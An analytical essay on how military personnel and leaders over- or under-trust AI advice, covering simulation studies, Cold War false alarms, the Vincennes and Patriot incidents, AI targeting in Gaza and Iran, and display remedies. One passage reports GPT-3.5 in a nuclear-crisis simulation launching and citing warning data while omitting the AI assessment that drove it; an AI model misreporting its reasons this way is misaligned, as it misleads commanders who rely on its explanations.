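*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. The essay doesn't give the size of the effect, so readers can't judge from it whether the aversion to AI was strong enough to change many decisions in a real campaign.

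If the software was less reliable than the officers, the participants were right to approve fewer of its strikes, so the result does not prove that they relied on AI too little.

The finding is also consistent with officers relying too much on both sources. For example, officers might approve 90 percent of the recommended strikes based on human intelligence and 80 percent of those based on AI, when only 60 percent of all the recommended strikes deserved approval. They would be more averse to AI than to people, but would still approve far too many of its recommendations.

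This may help reconcile the experiment with reports from Gaza. In a passage that a reader quoted on Schneier on Security, the paper mentions reports that many Israeli operators approved suggestions from Lavender, a targeting system, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such rapid decisions are probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* also says the military probably sets a threshold for when a strike is warranted. If so, an operator who approves a target quickly may be following orders about acceptable risk rather than trusting the software.

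The number of targets also matters. As an illustration, Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds 100 targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 in a day. A soldier who is skeptical of each recommendation in an experiment may check much less carefully when dozens are waiting.

Participants were less averse to AI when they had more information about what lay behind a recommendation, which the abstract calls "explainable AI" features. Shereshevsky says that more detailed information eliminated the gap between the human and AI groups. According to a reader's summary on Schneier's site, the added information was three points of source data, which resembles showing an officer the evidence more than explaining how the software reached its conclusion.

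Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky argue that the explanations encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. But closing the gap by approving more AI-recommended strikes is an improvement only if the additional strikes were justified.

### A false warning from an AI with a good record

The clearest evidence of excessive reliance comes from a simulated nuclear crisis. In *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao Burga asked 113 people to decide whether the United States should launch a preemptive nuclear strike on North Korea. Burga ran the experiment for an undergraduate honors thesis at Brown University, according to *Tao Burga*, a profile by the research organization IAPS. About two thirds of the participants reported no significant relevant expertise, and 9 percent had a military affiliation.

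Each participant went through five crises, with one minute and 45 seconds for each. They saw 25 early-warning indicators, such as whether North Korean communications were normal or had suddenly gone almost silent. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment, supposedly from a language model trained on military data, though Burga had written it to fit the experiment. Participants then estimated the chance of a North Korean launch and decided whether to strike. After each of the first four crises, they learned what North Korea had done.

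In the fifth crisis, the indicators suggested little danger, but the AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 percent and recommended a strike. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, faced a similar situation in 1983, when he correctly judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was false.

| Group | Share that launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% |
| AI that had been reliable in all four earlier crises | 31.4% |
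| AI that had failed badly in one earlier crisis | 9.1% |

The percentages are consistent with groups of 34, 35 and 44 people, of whom 3, 11 and 4 launched. If so, the main finding depends on eight extra launches, and the true effect of the reliable AI could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 41 percentage points. The direction of the effect is fairly convincing, but "three times as likely" is too precise to apply to a real warning center.

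Four correct assessments were also a weak reason for confidence. By the calculation behind the rule of three, a system that passes four independent trials could still have a true error rate as high as 53 percent. The participants could better judge the AI's assessment by comparing it with the 25 indicators they could see, since it was supposed to rest entirely on them. When the assessment contradicted those indicators, the AI had most likely made a mistake rather than used information the participants lacked.

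Trust in the AI only partly explains the launches. Participants tended to strike when they thought the chance of a North Korean attack was above roughly 61 percent. Someone with that cutoff, by the threshold formula, treats a needless nuclear strike as only about one and a half times as bad as failing to stop a real attack. A leader who considered it ten times as bad would need a probability of about 91 percent, and so would not strike even if they fully believed the AI's estimate of 67 percent.

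Burga calls the effect automation bias, but the experiment had no group that received the same false assessment from a human expert. Burga acknowledges that a credible human might have swayed people just as much. In that case, the problem would be that people defer too much to advice in general, and replacing the AI with an intelligence officer wouldn't fix it.

One failure was enough to bring launches back to about the level of the group without AI. In an earlier crisis, participants had seen the AI rate an obviously low risk as unreasonably high. Burga concludes that this made them more critical of its advice. They may have become more discerning, or they may have stopped listening to the AI. The fifth crisis can't show which, because ignoring the AI was the right choice. A further crisis in which the AI correctly spotted a danger that people had overlooked would have shown whether the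 failure improved their judgment or replaced overtrust with undertrust.

Burga also ran the experiment on two older language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, instead of people. Without AI advice, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. With advice from the apparently reliable AI, GPT-3.5 launched in nine runs out of ten and GPT-4 in four out of ten. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 justified the decision by calling the warning data high-risk and didn't mention the AI's assessment. A commander who read those five explanations would think that a second system had found independent evidence of an attack. Newer models might behave differently, but this result is a reason to be cautious about using one model to check another.

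### When people can see for themselves

In simulations of battlefield decisions reported by the Australian Army Research Centre, AI-generated information had no detectable effect, good or bad, on people's choices. The study considered vision AI, which is software that detects, tracks and labels objects on a screen, for example as a vehicle or a person. Participants seemed confident enough in what they saw themselves to disregard the labels.

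The Australian researchers found no detectable difference, which challenges the common assumption that people will give AI information at least some weight once it appears on the screen. An armed force could buy an accurate system, train people to use it and gain nothing if they ignore it. However, the finding doesn't prove that there was no difference, and the researchers caution against concluding that such tools will have no effect in real operations.

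Ignoring the software's label is harmless when the person's own view is better, but it is undertrust when the software can detect something the person can't, such as a camouflaged vehicle. The average effect across all decisions could hide cases of both kinds.

### Why the results differ

The experiments asked different questions about reliance, which accounts for much of the apparent conflict.

| Experiment | Participants | Decision | What AI advice was compared with | Main result |
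|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | About 9,000 adults in nine countries | Identify an aircraft | Human advice, by level of AI background | Most switching at middling AI background |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 civilians | Identify an aircraft | The same AI advice given to civilians | Cadets followed wrong advice less often |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Approve a strike | Intelligence from human officers | Fewer approvals with AI |
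| Burga | 113 people, mostly without relevant expertise | Launch a nuclear strike | No advice, or an AI that had failed | More launches with an apparently reliable AI |
| Australian Army Research Centre | People in a battlefield simulation | Battlefield choices | Decisions without AI inputs | No detectable difference |

Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky compared AI with human intelligence, while Burga compared it with no advice. Both results could hold for the same officer, who might give an AI's warning less weight than a colleague's but still be more likely to act after it than after no warning. Members of the public in Horowitz and Kahn's survey had no fixed preference for people or machines. They switched their answers most often for a well-tested human, but when the adviser was still in testing, they switched more often for an AI.

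The system's track record probably explains some of the rest, because a good record makes people less watchful. Burga's participants watched the AI succeed four times, whereas those in the aircraft experiments read only a sentence about their AI's testing. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

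A more accurate system can be safer even if its users catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose one system is wrong once in 100 cases and its users catch 30 percent of its errors, while another is wrong ten times in 100 and its users catch 70 percent. The first lets through 0.7 errors per 100 cases and the second lets through 3. Automation bias is worse with the first system, but fewer of its errors go uncaught, though in a war room even one uncaught error could start a war.

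Tasks also differ in how easily people can check the advice. The Australian participants relied on what they could see for themselves, and in Horowitz and Kahn's survey people switched about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice in the harder rounds. Burga's participants could read every indicator, but had an average of only about four seconds for each. Someone judging an adversary's intentions has no image to check, so indifference to AI in a visual task is weak evidence that people would be skeptical of it in a cabinet room.

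High stakes seem to make people more cautious about AI in some situations but not others. The Israeli participants were most reluctant to rely on it when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, yet Burga's participants followed a machine into a nuclear war. This may be because the targeting task made the harm from acting obvious, while the nuclear warning made waiting seem just as dangerous. Nobody has tested this directly, but an experiment could have the same AI recommend restraint to some participants and attack to others.

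The studies also sampled different groups. The Israelis were military personnel using a replica of a real system to judge strikes, the cadets were students with some military training, and most of Burga's participants were neither military personnel nor cadets. Only the aircraft experiments gave civilians and future officers the same task. We can't conclude from Burga's result that generals would launch, or from the West Point result that they wouldn't.

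### Leaders, groups and real stress

None of these experiments tested serving political leaders or the most senior commanders. Horowitz and Kahn argued that the general public was a suitable sample for their experiment partly because identifying aircraft is a job for relatively junior personnel. That reasoning is sound for their task, but it also means their results are little evidence of how a president or chief of staff would behave. Burga suggests that senior leaders might be more willing than the participants to make an effort, and more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. But they will usually have less time than the analysts who brief them to examine the underlying evidence.

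They also rarely decide alone. The experiments recorded individual choices, whereas a cabinet hears a briefing, argues and often defers to its most senior member. One skeptic might persuade the others to question a false warning, or several advisers who had all read the same AI assessment might reassure one another that it was right. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures could also require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. In that case, the officers' personal judgment would offer little protection, and an experiment on individuals would miss the problem. The researchers suggest testing teams instead.

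Stress could make military personnel rely on AI more or less. Burga expects that some people would be more vigilant in a real crisis because so much would depend on the decision. But fear, fatigue and overload could make them rely on the AI more, especially if it had performed well for years rather than in four short exercises.

Crews under pressure have relied on automated systems both too little and too much. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. In 2003, two accidents involving Patriot missile batteries killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in automated identification and partly to an organizational habit of accepting the automated settings. These cases don't show which error is more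 common.

The experiments on aircraft and nuclear warning also did not measure errors of omission, in which people miss a danger because the machine raised no alarm. In the aircraft task, participants who received no advice had no chance to reconsider their answer, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. Burga's final crisis tested a false alarm. Researchers could test for omission by giving participants alarming indicators while a trusted AI reported no danger, then counting how many still raised readiness.

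## How can misplaced trust or distrust escalate a crisis?

People can escalate a crisis by trusting a machine's error and responding with a threatening act, or by distrusting information that would have stopped them. Automated systems have contributed to false nuclear alarms and deadly shootdowns, but no public evidence shows that modern AI has started a war. The cases up to 2003 involved ordinary computers and automated air defenses rather than modern AI, but they are still useful because people had to decide within minutes whether to believe a machine.

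| How a crisis could worsen | Best case | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders believe a false warning | American alarms of 1979 and 1980, Soviet alarm of 1983 | The false warnings did, but nobody launched in response |
| A crew misreads or rejects correct data | USS Vincennes, 1988 | Yes |
| Operators follow a wrong classification | Patriot batteries, 2003 | Yes, against friendly aircraft during a war |
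| Speed leaves too little time to check | Gaza, and Iran in 2026 | Rapid AI-assisted targeting did, but its part in particular errors is disputed |
| Advice narrows the options or confirms a belief | The KGB's RYaN program, 1980s | Partly, with an older computer model |
| One side misreads the other's machines | Iran's reaction to the Vincennes shootdown | Only without AI, so the AI version is theoretical |

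### Believing a false warning

A false warning can start a nuclear war only if a computer reports an attack that isn't happening, watch officers pass the report on, and leaders launch before they discover the mistake. On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, showed a massive Soviet strike because data from a test scenario had entered the live warning system. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, though he was not aboard. Within minutes, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found that none had detected a launch.

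A faulty computer chip caused another alarm on June 3, 1980. NORAD routinely sent other command posts test messages that listed zero incoming missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos, so displays showed 2 missiles and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing, the command posts' displays didn't match, and the sensors again showed no missiles.

Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, described in a memoir how one of these alarms nearly reached President Carter. A military aide woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, and eventually reported 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski was about to call the president when the aide rang again to say it was a false alarm.

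In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Petrov later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more missiles, that the satellite system was new and untrustworthy, and that ground radars had seen nothing. He also admitted that he had been unsure. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the alarm.

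Petrov's argument that a real attack would be massive was weaker than it looks. It would have failed in 1979, when the screens falsely showed such an attack. The radars also could not have seen real missiles in the first minutes, so the lack of detections initially proved little. Doubt was still a sound starting point, because most alarms about very rare events are false. But it took a check of sensors that did not share the computer's fault to settle the American alarms.

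Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes that nuclear war "could have easily resulted" if Petrov had trusted the machine. That is hard to know, because Petrov's superiors could still have waited for the radars. Horowitz is more convincing on how AI could weaken such safeguards. No large record of nuclear attacks exists, so developers would have to train warning software on simulated ones. An armed force that trusted the software completely might employ fewer watch officers, and those who remained might stop questioning the output. Combining satellite and radar data into a single AI assessment could also make errors harder for officers to catch if they could no longer see the separate readings, which exposed the 1979 error.

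### Misreading correct data

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's combat system, AEGIS, tracks aircraft by radar and helps the crew identify and engage them. It recorded the plane climbing after takeoff, but sailors reported a fighter descending toward the ship. The captain fired about seven minutes after the plane took off.

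According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), AEGIS correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew failed to recognize this. The Navy's inquiry, however, found that AEGIS had recorded a civilian transponder code and a rising altitude, but sailors had to assign the plane's identity themselves. One of them also picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft at the same airfield. No display showed the altitude trend, so the crew had to work out from changing numbers whether the plane was climbing. The crew seems to have misread the system more than distrusted it.

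The crew of the USS Vincennes were fighting Iranian gunboats when they shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier. The inquiry concluded that stress and expectation may have led the crew to distort the data unconsciously. One officer warned that the plane might be an airliner, but the other reports fitted the attack the crew expected.

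A similar problem contributed to the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Horowitz presents the crash as a case of pilots trusting an autopilot that wrongly indicated they were safe. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on the French investigation, report instead that the autopilot had already shut off and the pilots did not recognize that the plane was stalling. The computer was correctly warning them of the stall, but the warning came amid many other alerts. Their account makes the crash more like the Vincennes case than a case of blind trust in a machine.

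At the strategic level, a cabinet that expects an attack might dismiss a correct AI assessment that the adversary's troops are only on exercise. There is no public case of a cabinet doing this with AI advice, but people sometimes distrust machines for reasons other than performance. Horowitz cites survey research in which soldiers calling for air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones with identical capabilities.

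### Following a wrong classification

The U.S. Army's Patriot missile batteries had nearly the opposite problem during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The system misclassified a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 as enemy missiles, and the batteries shot them down, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site.

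The system classified the Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired. In the F/A-18 case, an officer ordered a battery to ready its launchers against what seemed to be a ballistic missile. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, without a separate order to fire.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, reviewed the Patriot system's performance and found a series of human and machine failures. Kahn and colleagues explain that Army guidance made automatic engagement the default and that training relied on rote drills. Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system "without question", partly because of Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. When a person did confirm a shot, the confirmation provided little protection.

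The Army had crews rely on its missile-defense system's classifications because a ballistic missile leaves so little time to respond. A crew that checked every classification might let a real missile through. The Navy ran AEGIS, a very similar system, with more people and more emphasis on their judgment, and an AEGIS crew still shot down an airliner. There were too few accidents to tell which approach was safer.

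None of the Patriot incidents led to escalation, because they happened within one coalition during a war. If a battery made the same mistake during a standoff and shot down a neighbor's patrol plane, the neighbor's government would have to decide whether to retaliate, probably before anyone had examined the software.

### When there is no time to check

AI can produce targets faster than people can examine them. In 2024, Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that the Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name, although a check had found the software wrong in about 10 percent of cases. If that error rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. The Israeli military denies using AI to identify militants and says analysts must verify every target independently.

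The American campaign against Iran was faster still. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Maven, or about one every 86 seconds. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. These figures don't show how long anyone spent on each target, because many teams worked in parallel and had selected some of the targets years earlier.

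The Pentagon's AI chief told a Palantir conference that commanders could now identify a target, choose a plan and act on it in one system. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, was more concerned about whether anyone checks the results afterward than about who decides. Without those checks, an armed force can't know whether its software is improving.

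Horowitz also describes how governments that fear losing a war fought at machine speed might adopt riskier nuclear postures, such as launching on warning of an attack or authorizing lower-ranking commanders to fire nuclear weapons. There is no public evidence that AI has yet caused a government to do either.

### AI's part in the Minab school strike

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports 156 civilian deaths, 120 of them children. Other counts are higher. KEYT, an American broadcaster, cites Iranian state media's figure of 168 children and 14 adults.

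The U.S. government has not formally accepted responsibility. An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately of a strike on the school's site. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, which oversees American forces in the Middle East, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, but the Pentagon had not published them by late November.

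The accounts agree most about the outdated intelligence. According to Amnesty International satellite analysis cited by Air Force Times, the school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had been inside the compound until a wall was built between 2013 and 2016. The school also had its own website. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarizes a Los Angeles Times investigation, which found that an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019. The analyst used a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. People reviewed the building several more times without updating its entry.

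Whether AI contributed to the strike is disputed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was an unlikely cause and that human error was probably to blame. Former military officials and others familiar with the campaign told Albergotti (2026) the same in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. They said the compound was probably on a target list that people had built over decades, and that AI might have caught the error by comparing old and new satellite images.

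Later reports gave AI a larger role in the strike. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation of an unreleased Pentagon review. Officials involved in the review said that overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staffing cuts. The headline names only AI, so it goes further than the findings. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision.

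All of these claims could be true. People may have left a school in the database as a naval facility, Maven may have recommended it based on that entry, and an officer may have approved it. The Pentagon says Maven doesn't select targets on its own and can't correct the official database. If this is what happened, reviewers who trusted Maven's recommendation were relying on an outdated database entry.

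It is still unknown whether the strike would have happened without Maven, or whether reviewers checked less carefully because of it. Target vetting, a further check of the underlying intelligence, was optional, and the Los Angeles Times could not establish whether anyone had requested it. Records of who added the site, how long reviewers spent on it and which images they saw could answer much of this. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target, but Congress has not obtained a public answer. At a September hearing on military AI, witnesses warned that human approval might not ensure human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). But the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists only researchers and advocates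 as witnesses, with nobody from the Pentagon.

Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that it is too narrow to ask only whether an AI system mistook the school in Minab for a military target. That seems right, since the software could have processed every record correctly and still helped people act faster on a bad one. But Minab is evidence about errors during a war, and it doesn't show AI turning a crisis into a war.

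### Advice that narrows the options or confirms a belief

A decision-support system can escalate a crisis without making a factual error. If it offers a leader five kinds of strike and no way to negotiate, the leader may conclude that the only choice is which strike to order. The language models in Payne's simulated nuclear crises never chose any of the eight available concessions. Staff can also reinforce a leader's existing fear of a threat by asking the system for evidence of it, then presenting the output as independent confirmation.

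The closest historical case is RYaN, a program that the Soviet KGB began in 1981 to detect preparations for an American nuclear attack. Moscow ordered officers abroad to watch for signs such as lights burning late in defense ministries. Some officers sent alarming reports that they didn't believe, because headquarters had asked for such reports. The KGB also used a computer model with about 40,000 weighted factors to compare Soviet and American power, and the results suggested that the Soviet Union was falling behind. Leaders who already feared a surprise attack received what looked like new evidence. Historians disagree about how close that fear came to causing a war in 1983, and it is unclear whether the model changed any decision.

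The Iran war may be a modern example of narrowed options. Feldstein argues that targeting systems are designed to produce as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet in November Iran was still attacking American forces and the few tankers using the Strait of Hormuz.

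But American commanders also counted targets in Korea and Vietnam, before the software existed. O'Connor writes that the Trump administration put unprecedented faith in automated systems when it went to war, but the article's evidence is about how American forces chose targets. It doesn't show that an AI forecast persuaded anyone to start the war.

### Misreading the other side's machines

Suppose one country's software recommends dispersing aircraft, moving air defenses and raising readiness, and a commander approves all three within ten minutes. The adversary sees a coordinated move and assumes the leadership planned it as preparation for an attack. The adversary mobilizes, the first country's software classifies this as hostile, and the result is inadvertent escalation.

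A government that overestimates a rival's reliance on AI may fear an automatic response and strike first, while one that underestimates it may press harder, expecting people on the other side to pause and think. Horowitz points out that outsiders can't directly observe how autonomous a system is, and that it is hard to persuade an adversary that a software failure was an accident.

The Cold War system Perimeter shows how uncertain such judgments can be. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and the Soviet General Staff didn't respond, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send the order to fire. Experts still disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. American leaders in a Cold War crisis would have known even less.

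Iran's reaction to the Vincennes shootdown is the closest real case of mistaking such an error for an intentional act. Iran's government called the attack deliberate, and some historians think fear of a wider American war helped persuade it to accept a cease-fire about two weeks later. If so, misreading an accident helped end a war, though another government might have retaliated.

### How stress, rank and agreement make errors harder to stop

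Stress favors quick, intuitive judgment over slower reasoning. It makes a Patriot crew more likely to accept the label on the screen, and a crew like that of the Vincennes more likely to see the attack it expects. It can also make a leader too quick to infer a hostile motive from an adversary's ambiguous move. In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers had a few minutes to check other data, which was enough time to recognize that the alarms were false.

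People can trust automation too much even when their training and clear evidence contradict it. Horowitz cites experiments by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. Those with the aid missed events it had not flagged, and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other, fully valid indicators.

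A mistake becomes harder to correct as it moves up the chain of command. Once a general has briefed an assessment, a junior analyst who doubts it has to challenge the general as well as the software. Pressure also comes from above, as in RYaN, where subordinates supplied what headquarters wanted. In a fast targeting campaign, a reviewer may hesitate to delay a strike that senior officers are expecting.

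An institution can defend a machine's output for years. Kahn and colleagues describe how Britain's Post Office prosecuted 736 people who ran its branches because of a faulty accounting system. Managers found it easier to believe that hundreds of these people were stealing than that the software was wrong.

People can become more confident when others agree with them, even if no one has new evidence. Several sailors on the Vincennes believed they were facing an attack, and each report made the next one more plausible. Advisers who have all read the same AI summary could reinforce one another in the same way. Ordinary software tests would not detect this effect. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) criticizes model evaluations for providing little information about how people use AI under time pressure and in a hierarchy.

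### Could AI make a crisis safer?

AI could also give leaders more time. Horowitz argues that recognizing a missile launch faster would leave leaders more of the flight time to deliberate and reduce the pressure to act on a false warning. AI might also prevent errors by tired or poorly trained people. Distrusting a system that worked would be dangerous because leaders would lose the time and information that could expose a false alarm.

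Faster launch detection would probably save little time, because infrared satellites can detect an intercontinental missile's launch within a minute or so, and the missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. AI might save more time by comparing reports for a briefing, or by spotting preparations days earlier. But leaders benefit only if they spend the extra time checking. Cooper praised AI in March because it helped American leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react", which suggests that commanders may instead act sooner.

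Uncertainty about AI may also make governments cautious. Horowitz points out that armed forces want their weapons to work, that they test them strictly, and that leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. The United States, Britain, France and China have all said they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions. Horowitz suggests that slightly too little trust could help guard against automation bias in missile warning.

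Horowitz expects trust to change as a technology matures. At first, enthusiasm leads people to trust it too much. Accidents and disappointment may then lead them to trust it too little, even as it improves, until experience teaches them how far to trust it. By this account, the early period is the most dangerous.

There was little sign of lost trust in AI in the first months after Minab. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system so it could flag inconsistent intelligence and help analysts tell military buildings from civilian ones. Central Command also expanded its use of AI to check intelligence, and the number of Maven users roughly doubled between January and September. This could be sensible if the main fault was an old database, but it suggests that a terrible error won't necessarily make an armed force more cautious about AI, at least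 in conventional war.

### Does a secure nuclear force make dangerous uses of AI less likely?

Horowitz argues that states confident in their second-strike capability (their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack) are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways. A government that expects its missile submarines to survive can wait to find out whether a warning is real. A government that fears losing its weapons or leaders in a surprise attack has more reason to automate warning and response, even with software it can't fully test.

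Suppose a leader is deciding whether to launch on warning. Under the threshold formula, if waiting through a real attack would do as much harm as launching by mistake, the leader should launch once an attack is more than 50 percent likely. If surviving submarines cut the harm from waiting to a tenth of the harm from a mistaken launch, the threshold rises to about 91 percent. A leader with such submarines therefore gains little from faster but less certain warning.

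Some evidence fits the idea that countries are more drawn to automating nuclear weapons when they feel militarily weaker. The United States, which has a secure submarine force, decided against an uncrewed version of its new B-21 nuclear bomber. Russia, which considers itself weaker in conventional forces, has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear bombers and in Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. Horowitz expects North Korea and perhaps Pakistan to find automation more tempting for the same reason.

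Russia is an awkward case, however, because its missile submarines and mobile launchers should make it fairly confident that it could retaliate. Horowitz explains this by arguing that a state with weaker conventional forces may rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That is plausible, but a theory that allows either nuclear vulnerability or conventional weakness as the cause is harder to disprove. Russia and North Korea are also autocracies, and Horowitz argues separately that autocrats may prefer machines to soldiers who could disobey. These explanations are difficult to separate because so few states have nuclear weapons.

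China's position is mild evidence against the theory. Its nuclear force has long been smaller and more vulnerable than the American one, yet in November 2024 the two countries' presidents agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. Such a pledge is easy to make, and outsiders can't check whether China's warning systems comply with it.

AI can also change how confident a state feels in its ability to retaliate. Horowitz describes how drones might track mobile launchers and how sensors in narrow seas might detect submarines. He doubts that either would soon make a disarming strike practical, since launchers move and the oceans are hard to monitor. But a government could lose confidence before its forces actually became vulnerable. A state with secure forces could therefore push a rival toward dangerous automation by improving its own surveillance. Automation could also restore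 confidence. A system like Perimeter, which is designed to ensure retaliation even if the leaders die, might make those leaders more willing to wait, though it adds a risk of accidents.

The argument also covers only part of the problem facing a war room. Secure nuclear forces did not stop the United States from using AI at great speed against Iran, which had no nuclear arsenal to retaliate with. Those forces may have made it easier for American officers to wait during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, but they did not prevent the alarms. Horowitz treats the link between second-strike confidence and AI as an empirical question for the years ahead. A good test would be whether states automate more after they lose confidence in their forces, but governments keep both their fears and their warning software secret.

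## Do better displays, explanations and training correct trust?

Better displays and explanations often change how much people follow AI advice, but they seldom make people better at telling good advice from bad. Practice with quick feedback has worked better, though only in simple tasks and within a single session. A remedy corrects trust if people reject more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice, or accept more right advice without accepting more wrong advice. Most of the experiments tested members of the public on ordinary tasks such as pricing cars, so the effect sizes may not carry over to a military headquarters.

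### Showing a confidence figure

A confidence figure should help users judge when to be careful. An analyst who sees 95 percent beside one forecast and 55 percent beside the next can spend the available time checking the second. This works only if the figures are accurate and people act on them.

Nizri and colleagues tested whether people respond to more accurate probabilities. Their software's stated probabilities differed from observed frequencies by an average of 8.9 percentage points for rain and 6.4 for loan repayment, and calibration cut those gaps to 0.8 and 0.6 points. In the rain experiment, 150 people each saw 20 forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the loan experiment, 175 people rated how likely they were to approve each of 20 loans, before and after seeing the software's forecast. Each person saw one of five versions of the forecasts,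 learned the real outcome after each decision and rated their trust in the software.

Calibrating the forecasts did not, on its own, change people's trust or how closely their decisions followed the forecasts. Their decisions followed the forecasts more closely when Nizri and colleagues also adjusted the calibrated figures to offset the way people distort probabilities. For example, if people treat 90 percent as 80 percent, the software displays 90 percent when the calibrated figure is 80 percent.

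A war room would be unwise to copy that adjustment, because an officer who entered the displayed 90 percent into the threshold formula, or sent it to another headquarters, would overstate the danger. People can also follow a forecast more closely without knowing when to doubt it.

The experiment suggests that people don't notice calibration, but it is weaker evidence that calibration is useless. Calibration mostly keeps the forecasts in the same order, so people who respond roughly in proportion to the displayed figure will track it about equally well before and after calibration. A commander who acts only when the probability exceeds a set threshold could still make better decisions with calibrated figures.

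Displaying an AI's high confidence can also discourage users from checking its output. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, describes a study in which showing the AI's certainty improved clinicians' diagnoses overall, but their performance fell when the displayed certainty was high.

### Giving reasons and sources

An explanation should help a user find the flaw in bad advice, but it can also make bad advice more convincing. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 320 people in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, a study led by the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. Participants predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Some saw only a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, while others also saw an explanation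 in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

None of the explanations detectably changed accuracy. People who saw neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than those who saw only its prediction, and an exploratory analysis suggested that much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. Extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down and didn't clearly increase reliance. So telling a vendor to keep the wording neutral wouldn't solve the problem.

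In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations improved overall results but did not help people reject wrong advice. The 240 participants, judging used-car prices, followed correct advice 75 percent of the time with explanations and 70 percent without. Because the AI was right in three quarters of the cases, following it more often usually helped. An armed force could see the same improvement in an exercise and conclude that its officers had become better at spotting errors. In a new kind of crisis where the software was usually wrong, following it more often would make their decisions worse.

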